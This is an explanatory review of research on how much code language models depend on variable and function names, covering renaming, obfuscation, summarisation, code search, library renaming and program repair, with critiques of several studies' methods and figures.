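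The table also includes three "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by training existing small models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Each is listed below the model it started from. The training raised accuracy by 26 to 28 points, but the loss from renaming grew in two of the three pairs and shrank in the third. The distilled models still got at least a third of the programs wrong, whereas the reasoning models that Lam and colleagues found steady were right more than 93% of the time to begin with. Reasoning probably protects a model from renaming only when the model is accurate enough that unfamiliar names rarely cause mistakes.

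Spiess and colleagues also tested models on new inputs. They made ten for each of 684 programs by altering the published input without changing its type, then ran the programs to find the correct outputs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.10% on the published inputs and 99.36% on the new ones, and GPT-5 Nano scored 96.78% and 96.61%. A model that had only memorised CRUXEval's published outputs would have failed on the new inputs, so memorised outputs can't explain these two models' high scores. The 11 small open models scored about one point lower on the new inputs, on average.

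The stricter measure in the table's last column counts a program as solved only if the model gets all ten new inputs right. For a set of programs *P*, it is

(1/|*P*|) × the sum over programs *p* of ∏ᵢ 1[the model is right on input *i* of *p*],

where the bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single error makes the whole product 0. GPT-5.2 averaged 79.61% on the new inputs but got all ten right for only 56.14% of the programs. Spiess and colleagues see this as a sign that the model's understanding is less reliable than its 99% suggests.

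The measure penalizes occasional mistakes, and the penalty grows with the number of inputs. If GPT-5.2's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all ten inputs right for only about 10% of programs (0.7961 to the tenth power). It actually got all ten right for 56%, which means its errors were concentrated in particular programs, as one would expect if some were too hard for it in that experiment.

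### Why GPT-5.2's drop is suspect

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on the published benchmark and lost about 20 points or more when either the names or the inputs changed. These drops suggest memorisation, but a third result from the same paper doesn't fit that explanation.

Spiess and colleagues tested whether models could predict that a program would crash. They used a longer prompt to tell the model to track the type of every value and report any error the program would raise. They also tried this prompt on programs that run normally. The table shows accuracy in percent for every combination. The first four rows cover 684 programs, and the last two cover the wider set in the previous table.

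| Programs | Inputs | Prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Published | Original | 99.12 | 96.78 | 99.10 |
| Original | New | Original | 79.61 | 96.61 | 99.36 |
| Original | Published | Longer | 76.17 | 97.08 | 99.42 |
| Original | New | Longer | 75.98 | 96.87 | 99.33 |
| Renamed | Published | Original | 75.75 | 93.88 | 98.37 |
| Restructured | Published | Original | 76.40 | 87.92 | 95.79 |

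With the longer prompt, GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.12% to 76.17% on the same programs and inputs. The drop was almost the same as after renaming, even though no names had changed. The gap between published and new inputs also shrank, from 19.5 points to 0.2.

If familiar names had been helping the model recall memorised answers, they should have kept helping under the longer prompt. It is hard to see why a few extra instructions would remove all the benefit of having seen the answers, even if the model had memorised the benchmark together with the exact wording of its prompt.

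The 99% is more likely to be the anomalous figure. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the model's default reasoning effort as "none", and Spiess and colleagues used the default settings. The original CRUXEval prompt also tells the model to write only the answer. In Lam and colleagues' tests on CRUXEval, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored about 71% when they answered directly, while the reasoning models scored between 93% and 98%. A score of 76% to 80% is therefore plausible for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, and 99% is plausible with it. If reasoning was somehow on for the baseline run but off for the later runs, that would explain the whole pattern.

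Different defaults for reasoning effort would also explain why the small GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2 in every row except the first. According to Microsoft's documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, models older than GPT-5.1, which include GPT-5 Nano, reason at medium effort by default. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it generalise better. The difference in defaults is a simpler explanation.

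If the baseline is at fault, we can roughly estimate the true effect. GPT-5.2 scored about 80% on the new inputs with the original prompt. With the longer prompt, it wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, which accounts for most of the drop from 80% to 76%. So its baseline without reasoning may be around 80%, and renaming may have lowered its score by about four points, much like the other models. Renaming did not lower GPT-5.2's CRUXEval score in Orvalho's results, which gives some further reason for doubt, although the scoring there was probably lenient.

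A small rerun could settle the matter. It would use a fixed model version and set the reasoning effort explicitly, first to none and then to medium. At each setting, the model would answer the original and renamed programs under both prompts, along with the new inputs, in shuffled order so that no condition ran as a separate batch. The rerun would also record the number of reasoning tokens per answer.

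If GPT-5.2 scores about 80% on the original programs without reasoning, the 23-point drop was an artefact. If it still scores 99% without reasoning and falls to 76% after renaming, the effect is real and memorisation is a serious possible explanation. The next step would then be to check whether its wrong answers on new inputs match the published outputs. Until someone runs the test without reasoning, the drop shouldn't count as evidence that renaming badly hurts a leading model, or that GPT-5.2 memorised CRUXEval.

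### Translating obfuscated programs

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate programs from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python. They first obfuscated the programs, making them hard for people to read without changing their behaviour. Two of the five obfuscation methods replaced names in the code, one with numbered names such as `v0` and the other with random strings. The other three added code that never runs, removed comments and spacing, or applied CodeCipher, a tool that learns changes designed to confuse language models.

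Averaged over all five methods, the scores of the two strongest models barely changed. GPT-4.1 fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3% to 90.5%, although the paper's text describes this as a fall. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a middling model, fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, rose from 53.9% to 67.2%, but obfuscation is unlikely to make a program that much easier to translate. The experiment capped answers at 2,500 tokens, so some of the model's reasoning on the original programs may have been too long to fit.

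Wen and colleagues give separate results for each method only for Java, averaged over the seven models. The plain programs scored 54.1%, against 58.2% with numbered names and 56.6% with random ones. These averages look too low. After another step in the experiment, the seven models' individual Java scores average 61.2%, but the paper gives 53.6%, which is their sum divided by eight instead of seven. If all the averages contain the same error, it lowers them all without changing their order. Renaming therefore seems not to have reduced Java scores overall, though DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B's strange rise may account for some of the gain.

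This is limited evidence, for two reasons. Translation may depend less on names than output prediction does, because a model can copy `v0` from one language to another, line by line, without inferring what it stands for. The tasks also come from HumanEval, which has been public since 2021, and the model's input still includes the required function name and sometimes the original problem description. The model could identify the problem from either one and reproduce a memorised solution.

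In that other step, Wen and colleagues had each model restore the obfuscated code to a readable form before translating it. Six of the seven models did worse than when they translated the obfuscated code directly, partly because the restoration introduced mistakes, such as a loop that stopped one step too soon. Restoring names helped in some cases, though. GPT-4.1 mistranslated a binary search (a method that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it) when the variables `low`, `high` and `mid` had become `a`, `b` and `c`, but translated it correctly once the original names were restored.

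### The newest models and games without names

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published renaming results for the current leading models (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4). Even a renaming study from September 2026, *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues), tested no model newer than 2024. CRUXEval would be a poor test of newer models because Gemini 3 Pro already scores close to 100% on its short functions. Any remaining effect would have to show up on longer and harder programs.

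The best available evidence about the newest models comes from hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions and discards most of the programmer's names. In matching decompilation, hobbyists try to write source code, usually in C, that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. This used to take teams of volunteers years. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It*, reported in October that decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, was closing because AI had made the work much easier. The site's administrator, who uses the name Encounter, attributed the change to recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, working with human guidance and review.

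The check on this work compares compiled bytes, so most names don't affect the result. Renaming a local variable, for example, normally leaves the compiled instructions the same. The check is also stricter than an ordinary test, because two programs can behave identically and still compile to different bytes. Models that pass it for large parts of a game can do a great deal without the original names.

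Some names do survive, however, because developers sometimes leave behind symbols and debug information, which link parts of a compiled program to names in its source code. Encounter said that the newer models are better at "cross-referencing resources for symbols or debug information". gambiconf's blog post *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* notes that volunteers had already fully decompiled *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*. A model may have seen that code in training and could therefore recall it.

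Projects that started with little or no rebuilt code are better evidence. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes using the coding agent Claude Code to rebuild 51% of the 2001 Game Boy Advance game *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, starting from the raw game file. Lewis's *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* describes using coding agents to raise the share of matched code in the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2* from about 25% to about 75%, where progress stalled.

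These projects don't measure how much the missing names hinder the agent. An agent can compile its code, compare the result with the original and try again, so missing names might lead to extra attempts rather than failure. Measuring this would require giving the same model the same compiled functions with and without their symbols, then comparing how many it matched and how many attempts it needed.

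## When is relying on names part of understanding a program?

Relying on names is part of understanding a program when they carry information that the rest of the visible code lacks, such as what a class is for or what an unseen function does. It is a shortcut when the visible code already determines the answer, as in output prediction, where most models still lose accuracy after names are changed. For tasks between these cases, the value of a name depends on how often names are accurate.

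### Names as evidence

The function below multiplies its input by 0.2.

```python
def f(a):
    return a * 0.2
```

A program's names record what the programmer meant it to do, which its structure doesn't show. Tracing a function `f` can show that `f(50)` returns 10, but not whether that 10 is a tax, a tip or a discount. The name `restaurant_tip` would settle that. If the function were named `ten_percent_tip`, a reader could tell that it was wrong, because 10 is 20 percent of 50.

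Names also make up much of the code programmers read. In large open-source projects, identifiers account for about a third of the tokens and two thirds of the characters.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a name is worth. Suppose a reader can see only the first half of a function called `sort_scores`, which loops over a list and compares neighbouring items. The hidden half might swap items to sort the list, or it might only report whether the list is already in order. The reader thinks these equally likely. Suppose also that 90% of such sorting functions have a name that suggests sorting, but only 10% of the checking functions do. Then

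odds that it sorts = odds before seeing the name × P(name | sorts) / P(name | checks) = 1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 9,

so the name raises the probability of sorting from 50% to 90%.

Once the reader sees the hidden half of the function, which returns true or false and swaps nothing, the odds that the function sorts drop to 0. Multiplying those odds by 9 for the name still gives 0. For the same reason, names don't help predict a program's output when the reader can see the whole program and its input.

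This assumes that the reader never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the reader interprets code correctly only 80% of the time, and concludes that the function checks the list. On that evidence alone, the odds that it sorts the list are 1 to 4. The name multiplies those odds by 9, which raises the probability of sorting to 69%. For a reader who is right 99% of the time, the same name raises the probability to only 8%.

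A model that traces code poorly can therefore gain from relying on names, as long as most names are accurate. It doesn't need to remember any particular program to do this. On an output-prediction benchmark with accurate names, such a model will score higher than it would by tracing alone.

### Describing what code is for

Le and colleagues also asked their four models to summarise programs from ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference on qualities such as faithfulness and how well the summary captured the programmer's intent. The table gives the scores out of 100, pooled across the different kinds of renaming.

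| Model | LiveCodeBench, original | Renamed | ClassEval methods, original | Renamed | ClassEval classes, original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 70.1 | 65.9 | 44.6 | 87.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.7 | 82.1 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.6 | 78.4 | 56.2 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5 | 78.2 | 56.0 | 48.1 | 86.2 | 66.4 |

Renaming cost the class summaries 18.6 points on average, the method summaries about 10, and the LiveCodeBench summaries 3.4. (The paper's text gives Llama 4 Maverick's score on the renamed LiveCodeBench programs as 80.2, which would reduce the LiveCodeBench average to 2.9.)

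The difference between the benchmarks makes sense, because the purpose of a contest program is usually its algorithm. One LiveCodeBench function turns a string into a palindrome by comparing each letter with the one at the mirrored position and writing the alphabetically earlier letter in both places. Its summary was essentially the same after its variables were renamed. ClassEval's classes more often represent something outside the code. One has names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, and GPT-4o correctly described it as a Minesweeper game. After renaming, GPT-4o described changes to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game.

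Some of the loss on ClassEval is a real failure to read the code. Minesweeper has distinctive rules, and a good programmer might recognise them from a grid in which some cells raise the counts of their neighbours. Other purposes, like the tip in the earlier example, can't be recovered from structure. Le and colleagues call renaming essential for benchmarks that test summarisation, but a renamed benchmark would penalise models for missing information that no reader could recover. Asking experienced programmers to summarise the renamed classes could show how often this happens.

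The four models' class scores differed by at most 1.5 points with the original names, but by up to 18 points after renaming. The original benchmark therefore does not show the large differences in how well the models manage without those names, though it may still be a fair test of how well they summarise ordinary code.

GPT-4o judged all the summaries, including its own, so it may have favoured its own writing. Its method summaries scored almost 10 points higher than any other model's with the original names, but lowest after renaming. Simple favouritism doesn't explain this well, because it should have helped GPT-4o in both conditions. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o also gave its own summaries of the original code the lowest score of the four models. Still, a different judge might have found different gaps, so GPT-4o's 28.6-point loss is less certain than the finding that all four models lost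 at least 11 points on classes.

Contest programs can also be hard to describe without names. *The Code Barrier* (Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, most of them small, on the most complex solution to each of 250 Java problems from programming sites, with comments removed. Renaming lowered the share of accurate descriptions by 18.6 points on average, but by only about 7 for GPT-4o. Adding code that never runs lowered the share by 6.2 points, and encrypting the numbers and text in the programs lowered it by 21.4.

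These comparisons change more than the names. Each model described the plain programs itself, but for the altered programs it first rewrote the code in a readable form, and GPT-4o then described the rewritten version. One of the two models that judged the descriptions also differed between conditions. GPT-4o's own result is the easiest to interpret because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions in both conditions. Its loss is fairly close to the 3.3 points it lost on LiveCodeBench. The larger average loss may partly reflect how badly small models rewrite code.

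### Recognising and finding code

A function's steps determine whether it performs a bubble sort, whatever its name. Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, gave three models Java methods from real projects and asked them to rate how likely each method was to implement a given algorithm, such as bubble sort or binary search. They then repeated the test with random names.

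Recall, the share of real implementations that a model found, fell by 4 to 5 points (from 90% to 85% for Mixtral 8x22B). Precision, the share of the implementations a model reported that were real, rose by 5 points for GPT-4o mini, 12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17 for Mixtral (from 59% to 76%). F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, rose by 3 to 10 points.

The original names had helped the models find a few more implementations but had also caused many false alarms. Neumüller and colleagues suggest that some of these false alarms came from misleading or overly general names, such as a method called `sort` that isn't a bubble sort. They kept the rating thresholds that had worked best with the original names, so the improvement didn't come from retuning.

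The dataset may exaggerate the benefit of removing names. Its builders used text searches to find methods that looked relevant, then had people check them. Such searches tend to pick up methods that don't do what their names suggest, so misleading names are probably more common in this dataset than in ordinary code. If so, a name that suggested sorting would multiply the odds in the Bayesian example by much less than 9.

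Code search leaves a model less opportunity to read carefully. A typical search tool converts every function into a list of numbers in advance, so it doesn't trace a function to answer a particular query. It converts the query in the same way and ranks the functions by how closely their numbers match. *CLARC* tests this kind of search on 1,245 pairs of descriptions and functions in C and C++. The table shows the percentage of queries for which each of two tested models ranked the right function first.

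| Functions | Voyage, original | Neutral | Random | OpenAI, original | Neutral | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard types only | 81.0 | 76.1 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 |
| Custom types | 85.9 | 68.2 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 25.0 | 19.2 |
| Helper functions, code included | 74.4 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 66.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

The search models did more than match words. The benchmark's builders used language models to write the descriptions and told them to leave out identifier names, and a standard word-matching method ranked the right function first for at most about 10% of queries. The search models were probably connecting the meaning of the names with that of the description.

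Renaming reduced the models' performance least on functions that use only standard types. A custom type is defined outside the function that uses it, so its name may be the only clue to what it holds. This resembles the Bayesian example with half the function hidden. Performance also fell sharply on functions with helpers, even though the models could see the helpers' code. Length may be one reason, as these samples average 72 lines, compared with 13 for the other two groups.

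The researchers conclude that the models rely on surface features instead of understanding what code does. That is a fair criticism of a tool meant for obfuscated code, but a tool for ordinary repositories would be worse if it ignored names, because they are good evidence of what a function is for. Extra training on renamed code didn't end the reliance on names. CodeT5+ improved but still did worse without the original names, and OASIS got worse in every condition after training on random names.

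### How people cope without names

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science undergraduates to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Each student had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions, with pencil and paper but no computer tools. The researchers prepared several versions of each function, including one with uninformative names such as `var_bc5a` and one with misleading names. No student saw the same function twice.

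*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* reuses these functions to compare the students with seven small models. The table shows accuracy in percent for the students and the three models that scored highest with the original names.

| Group or model | Original | Uninformative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
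| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |

The students' overall accuracy hardly changed, with each drop amounting to two or three answers out of more than a hundred. But the results in the two languages were opposite. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 21.3% with uninformative names and 26.2% with misleading ones. In Python, it rose from 37.5% to 52.5% and 50.0%, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Python's original names had led students to guess hastily. Each of these percentages comes from between 47 and 67 answers about ten functions, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

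The study probably understates how much names help people. Even in the "original" version, the researchers had replaced every function's name, often the best clue, with `myFunct`. The students also spent about a minute longer on the altered code than on the original versions, which took 140 seconds on average, and careful reading may have made up for the missing names. With misleading names, correct answers generally took longer than wrong ones in both languages, as one would expect if students who hurried were more likely to trust the names.

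DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small distilled reasoning model, lost no accuracy with uninformative names but 12 points with misleading ones. Most of that loss was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, while in Python it fell from 70% to 65%. Only the misleading version had descriptive function names, so a false function name may have caused much of the loss.

These results do not yet show that people resist misleading names better than models do. The students started from a much lower score, so they had fewer correct answers to lose. The model's figures are averages over 21 prompts, some of which discouraged reasoning or allowed only a few tokens. A model with more room to reason might have lost less.

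The experts' apparent improvement with misleading names is even less certain. Their score of 55.6% is consistent with 15 correct answers out of 27, and the experts seem to be undergraduates with at least a year of experience in the language. So few answers are weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that experts rely more on structure than on names.

Earlier experiments give clearer evidence that people benefit from names. In controlled comparisons of the same code with different names, programmers tended to understand it better with full words or well-made abbreviations than with single letters. Nguyen and colleagues also cite experiments by Ceccato and others in which simple renaming could hinder people more than some elaborate kinds of obfuscation. Human readers therefore normally lose some accuracy or speed after renaming, so a similar loss in a model isn't enough to show that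 it doesn't understand the code.

### Separating helpful names from misleading ones

If names can both help and mislead, an ideal model would use them without being misled. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tried to make older neural networks for code do this. In one of their examples, a network correctly named a sorting function `sort`, but changed its answer to `open` when the variable `arr` was renamed `f`. Programmers often use `f` for a file, so the network had probably learned to associate the letter with functions that open files.

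Their method, CREAM, assumes that names affect an answer in two ways. They can help when the network interprets them together with the surrounding code, but they can mislead when they suggest an answer by themselves. CREAM therefore trains one network on three versions of each program: the code without its identifiers, the identifiers alone, and the whole program. Each version produces a score for every possible answer, and the final score is

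score = *Z*(code without names) + *Z*(whole program) + (1 − α) × *Z*(names alone),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the names-only score to remove. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Version | Score for `sort` | Score for `open` |
|---|---|---|
| Code without names | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Whole program | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Names alone | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Total with α = 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Total with α = 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

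With α = 0, the misleading `f` wins and the answer is `open`. With α = 0.6, the answer changes back to `sort`.

Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on programs whose identifiers they had replaced with others from the same dataset. When the task was to name a function, this replacement cut the F1 score of a network called CodeBERT from 40.8 to 17.9, averaged over six programming languages. CREAM raised the score on the renamed programs to 26.1, recovering about a third of the loss, and left the score on the original programs almost unchanged at 40.5. When the task was to detect faulty code, CREAM raised CodeBERT's accuracy on renamed programs from 57.2% to 62.0%.

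Much of the improvement came from CREAM's training rather than from subtracting the names-only score. On PHP functions, CodeBERT scored 23.4 after renaming, 31.3 with the training alone, and 35.8 with both. In fault detection, the subtraction added less than a point. These networks may mostly have needed training on code that has no names.

Scores on renamed programs kept rising as α approached 1, but scores on the original programs peaked at an α of around 0.6 and then fell. The names-only score therefore contains some useful evidence in ordinary code, although the method assumes it is purely misleading. The right weight for that evidence depends on how reliable the names are.

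CREAM is a training method, so it can't show how an existing commercial model uses names. It also doesn't test for memorised programs, because the link between `f` and opening files is a general association that a network can learn without remembering any particular function.

### Which tasks call for names

A good way to classify a task is to ask whether someone who read the visible code perfectly would still want the names. They would not need them to predict a program's output, so relying on names there is a shortcut, even if a sensible one for a model that traces code poorly. The same is true of recognising an algorithm when the whole function is visible, but names can help a reader decide where to look first in a large codebase.

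Even a perfect reader of code would often want the names when summarising a class, because the structure may not show what the class is for. The same is true in code search when a function depends on code the reader can't see. Some faults can be seen only when a name and the code disagree, as with `ten_percent_tip`. Using names is part of the skill in these tasks, so a lower score after renaming doesn't show that the benchmark is flawed.

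Even then, a model should rely on the code when a name conflicts with it. If a function called `find_longest_word` counts words, a good summary will describe it as counting words and ideally point out the mismatch. Misleading names are therefore a fairer test of summarisation than neutral ones, which mainly measure how much information is missing. Le and colleagues pooled the different kinds of renaming in their summarisation results, so it is unclear how often their models repeated a false name instead of correcting it.

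## Does writing or repairing code depend on familiar names?

It does, though how much depends on which names change. Models have done very badly at writing code when two built-in functions swap names or when a library's functions are renamed. Their performance usually drops much less when only the names a programmer chose are changed. These experiments don't establish that writing code depends on names more than reading it does.

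### Swapping two built-in functions

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether models notice that familiar names have changed their meaning. Python lets a programmer reassign the names of its built-in functions, as in the first line of their example:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

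Normally, `len` measures length and `print` displays a value. The first line swaps the two names, so the function should now contain `len(print(x))`, and the usual code, `print(len(x))`, is wrong.

The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a similar swap above each one. They then prepared two versions of each function's body, the original, which was now wrong, and a corrected one with the two names exchanged. They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two versions, without asking it to write the code, and counted the model as right if it gave the corrected version the higher probability.

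The test covered OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex models, Salesforce's CodeGen, Meta's OPT and Google's FLAN-T5, and every model scored zero. In the GPT-3, InstructGPT and OPT families, larger models tended to favour the wrong code more strongly, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Size made little difference in the CodeGen family, and the larger of the two Codex models did better than the smaller.

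These results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem because of the scoring method. The probability a model assigns to code reflects how often similar code appears in its training data, and programmers almost never swap `len` and `print`. A larger model may simply have learned programmers' habits better.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed both versions to four chat models and asked which was more likely to be correct. Anthropic's two Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were favoring the familiar but incorrect version. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, which left no room for reasoning. In a separate conversation where ChatGPT had room to explain, it correctly said that `print` would now run the length function, but still insisted on `print(len(x))`.

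This test differs from ordinary renaming. Changing `total` to `var3` removes a clue, while swapping built-in names makes a model's learned habits point to the wrong answer. The habit is sensible, since `len` is part of Python and almost always measures length. Failing the swap test shows that a model can't override a strong habit, but not that it would struggle with `var3`. When the researchers swapped ordinary functions instead of built-in ones, the GPT-3 models still favoured the wrong code, but less strongly, which fits the idea that more familiar names create stronger habits.

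### Newer models and changed meanings

There appear to be no published results on the built-in swap for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where models predict what a program does rather than write one. The models received programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules defining every symbol. In one condition, familiar operators traded meanings, so `+` subtracted and `-` added. In another, characters from a rare ancient script replaced the operators.

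With the normal meanings, o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored at least 99% on short programs. With swapped meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% or 98% and o3-mini scored 41% or 63%, depending on how the rules were written. GPT-5-mini scored 79%. Models without reasoning training scored at most 8%, even when the prompt asked them to work step by step.

Unfamiliar characters lowered scores less than swapped operators did. GPT-5-mini scored 94% or 99% with them, and o3-mini 84% or 95%. Much of the difficulty with swapped operators therefore came from their old meanings rather than from following new rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcame this difficulty on short programs but not on long, machine-generated ones. On those, its score fell from 69% to 26% or 39% with swapped operators, and to 47% or 49% with unfamiliar characters.

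In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, a 2026 case study, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote hard-to-read programs containing false names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes things apart. It kept that name in all five runs at temperature 0. Sometimes it kept a false name in the code but described the real operation correctly in a comment, so keeping a wrong name doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the program. It may have treated the names as something to preserve.

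### Libraries with new names

Programmers rely heavily on libraries, collections of ready-made functions. In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) renamed two popular Python libraries, pandas (for tables of data) and NumPy (for numerical work). In the pandas version, MonkeyEval, `pandas` became `monkey`, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe` and `isin` became `iscontain`. The NumPy version is BeatNumEval. Each version has 101 problems adapted from an existing benchmark.

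Codex's Pass@1 fell from 18.88% on the original pandas problems to 1.47% on the renamed ones. That drop is weak evidence about Codex's understanding, because nobody had told the model the new names, and even a skilled programmer couldn't have guessed one like `iscontain`.

A fairer comparison gives the model documentation for the functions it needs, in both the original and the renamed versions. Zan and colleagues did this with CodeGen and CodeGenAPI, a version of CodeGen they had trained further on code with documentation. The table shows Pass@1 in percent.

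| Model | Documentation | pandas, original | pandas, renamed | NumPy, original | NumPy, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | None | 14.24 | 0.95 | 19.31 | 5.15 |
| CodeGen | Needed functions | 11.21 | 2.14 | 21.41 | 9.47 |
| CodeGenAPI | None | 13.58 | 1.19 | 16.55 | 4.44 |
| CodeGenAPI | Needed functions | 19.96 | 4.59 | 24.83 | 9.62 |

Even with documentation, the scores on the renamed problems were 56% to 81% lower. But the documentation gave only each function's name, its inputs and a one-sentence description. Training had given the models much more information about how pandas and NumPy functions behave and work together, which they couldn't apply to the new names. Knowing a library well is a programming skill, so a benchmark that rewards it isn't necessarily flawed. Both models were very small by current standards, with 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

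Renamed problems stop being unfamiliar once models train on them, so later results on the same problems are hard to trust. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *EVOR* that Meta's CodeLlama solved 80.2% of the renamed pandas problems and 70.3% of the renamed NumPy problems without any documentation. They suspect that CodeLlama had trained on the benchmarks, which had been on GitHub since 2022. That seems likely, since the model would otherwise have had to guess many invented names.

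Su and colleagues built new tests by altering two other libraries, SciPy and TensorFlow. ChatGPT solved 17.6% of the SciPy problems without documentation and 32.4% with a standard method for finding relevant documentation. The researchers also merged functions and created new classes, so these scores don't isolate the effect of names.

More recent work uses new libraries instead of renaming. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) argues that modern models have already seen the libraries in older tests of this kind, and proposes using real libraries first released in 2024. *Learning from Execution* (2026) uses two such benchmarks, with 169 and 187 tasks. They test learning an unfamiliar library more realistically than renaming does, but have no version with familiar names for comparison.

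### Misspelled function names

When a model writes a function from scratch, it chooses its own variable names, so an experimenter can change only the names in the prompt. *ReCode* (2022) changed the function names in HumanEval. Some altered names contained typing errors or swapped letters, and others used a different style, such as `countWords` instead of `count_words`. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved every variant tested, up to five for each kind of change.

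Averaged over nine models, the score fell from 19.0% to 18.4% with the different style, 17.4% with swapped letters and 16.3% with typing errors. These losses are small, especially under such strict scoring, but they are weak evidence that the models don't need names. The altered names were still readable, and the English description of the task was unchanged.

A similar test in other programming languages found larger losses. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), swapping letters in function names lowered QwenCoder's score from 55% to 30% in Java, 57% to 47% in C++ and 60% to 39% in JavaScript. Magicoder lost 11 to 14 points. Part of the loss could be an artefact of the scoring, because if a model corrects the spelling of a function's name, a test that calls the misspelled name will fail even when the code is otherwise right.

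### Repairing programs after one name changes

In repair tasks, the model receives existing code, so an experimenter can rename anything in it. In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) started with 164 short Java programs, each with a deliberate bug. They renamed one identifier per program, using natural replacements such as `count` for `temp`, and separately tried five changes that kept the existing names. They tested five small models from the PLBART and CodeT5 families, all trained specifically for repair. A bug counted as fixed if at least one of a model's ten attempts succeeded.

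The published percentages seem to use the wrong denominator. The test that renamed local variables (those used only inside one function) covered 100 bugs, and one model's score fell from 14.53% to 6.54%. These figures equal 17/117 and 7/107, which suggests that the model fixed 17 bugs before renaming and 7 afterwards. The table's totals for all five models are estimates of the number of fixes, calculated the same way.

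| Change | Bugs per model | Fixes before | Fixes after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 100 | 133 | 54 | 59% |
| Add error-handling code | 114 | 159 | 109 | 31% |
| Replace a loop with another type | 142 | 227 | 203 | 11% |
| Rename a method | 149 | 224 | 208 | 7% |
| Add a line that prints a message | 173 | 240 | 228 | 5% |
| Rename a parameter | 162 | 228 | 226 | 1% |

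The table leaves out two changes. One applied to only seven bugs. The other, reversing the two sides of a comparison, lowered the published scores by 7% to 14%.

Renaming a local variable hurt repair by far the most, while renaming a parameter had almost no effect. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely on patterns of names learned in training, but this doesn't explain the difference, because the new names were chosen in the same way for both. Local variables may matter more for repair, or something may have gone wrong when Rabbi and Yang prepared those programs. Researchers could check for such an error by applying the human-written fixes to the renamed programs, using the new names, and seeing whether the programs still pass the tests.

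Until then, the 59% loss is a weak basis for general claims about repair. It also comes from small, specialised models and provides little evidence about current coding agents, which can run tests and correct their mistakes.

### Revising code after a review

Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, tested larger models on code revision, in which a model must change a Java method as a reviewer's comment requests. The examples came from real GitHub projects. They either gave the variables random five-letter names or shuffled the existing names among them, and updated any names in the reviewer's comment to match. They also tried seven changes to the structure of the code.

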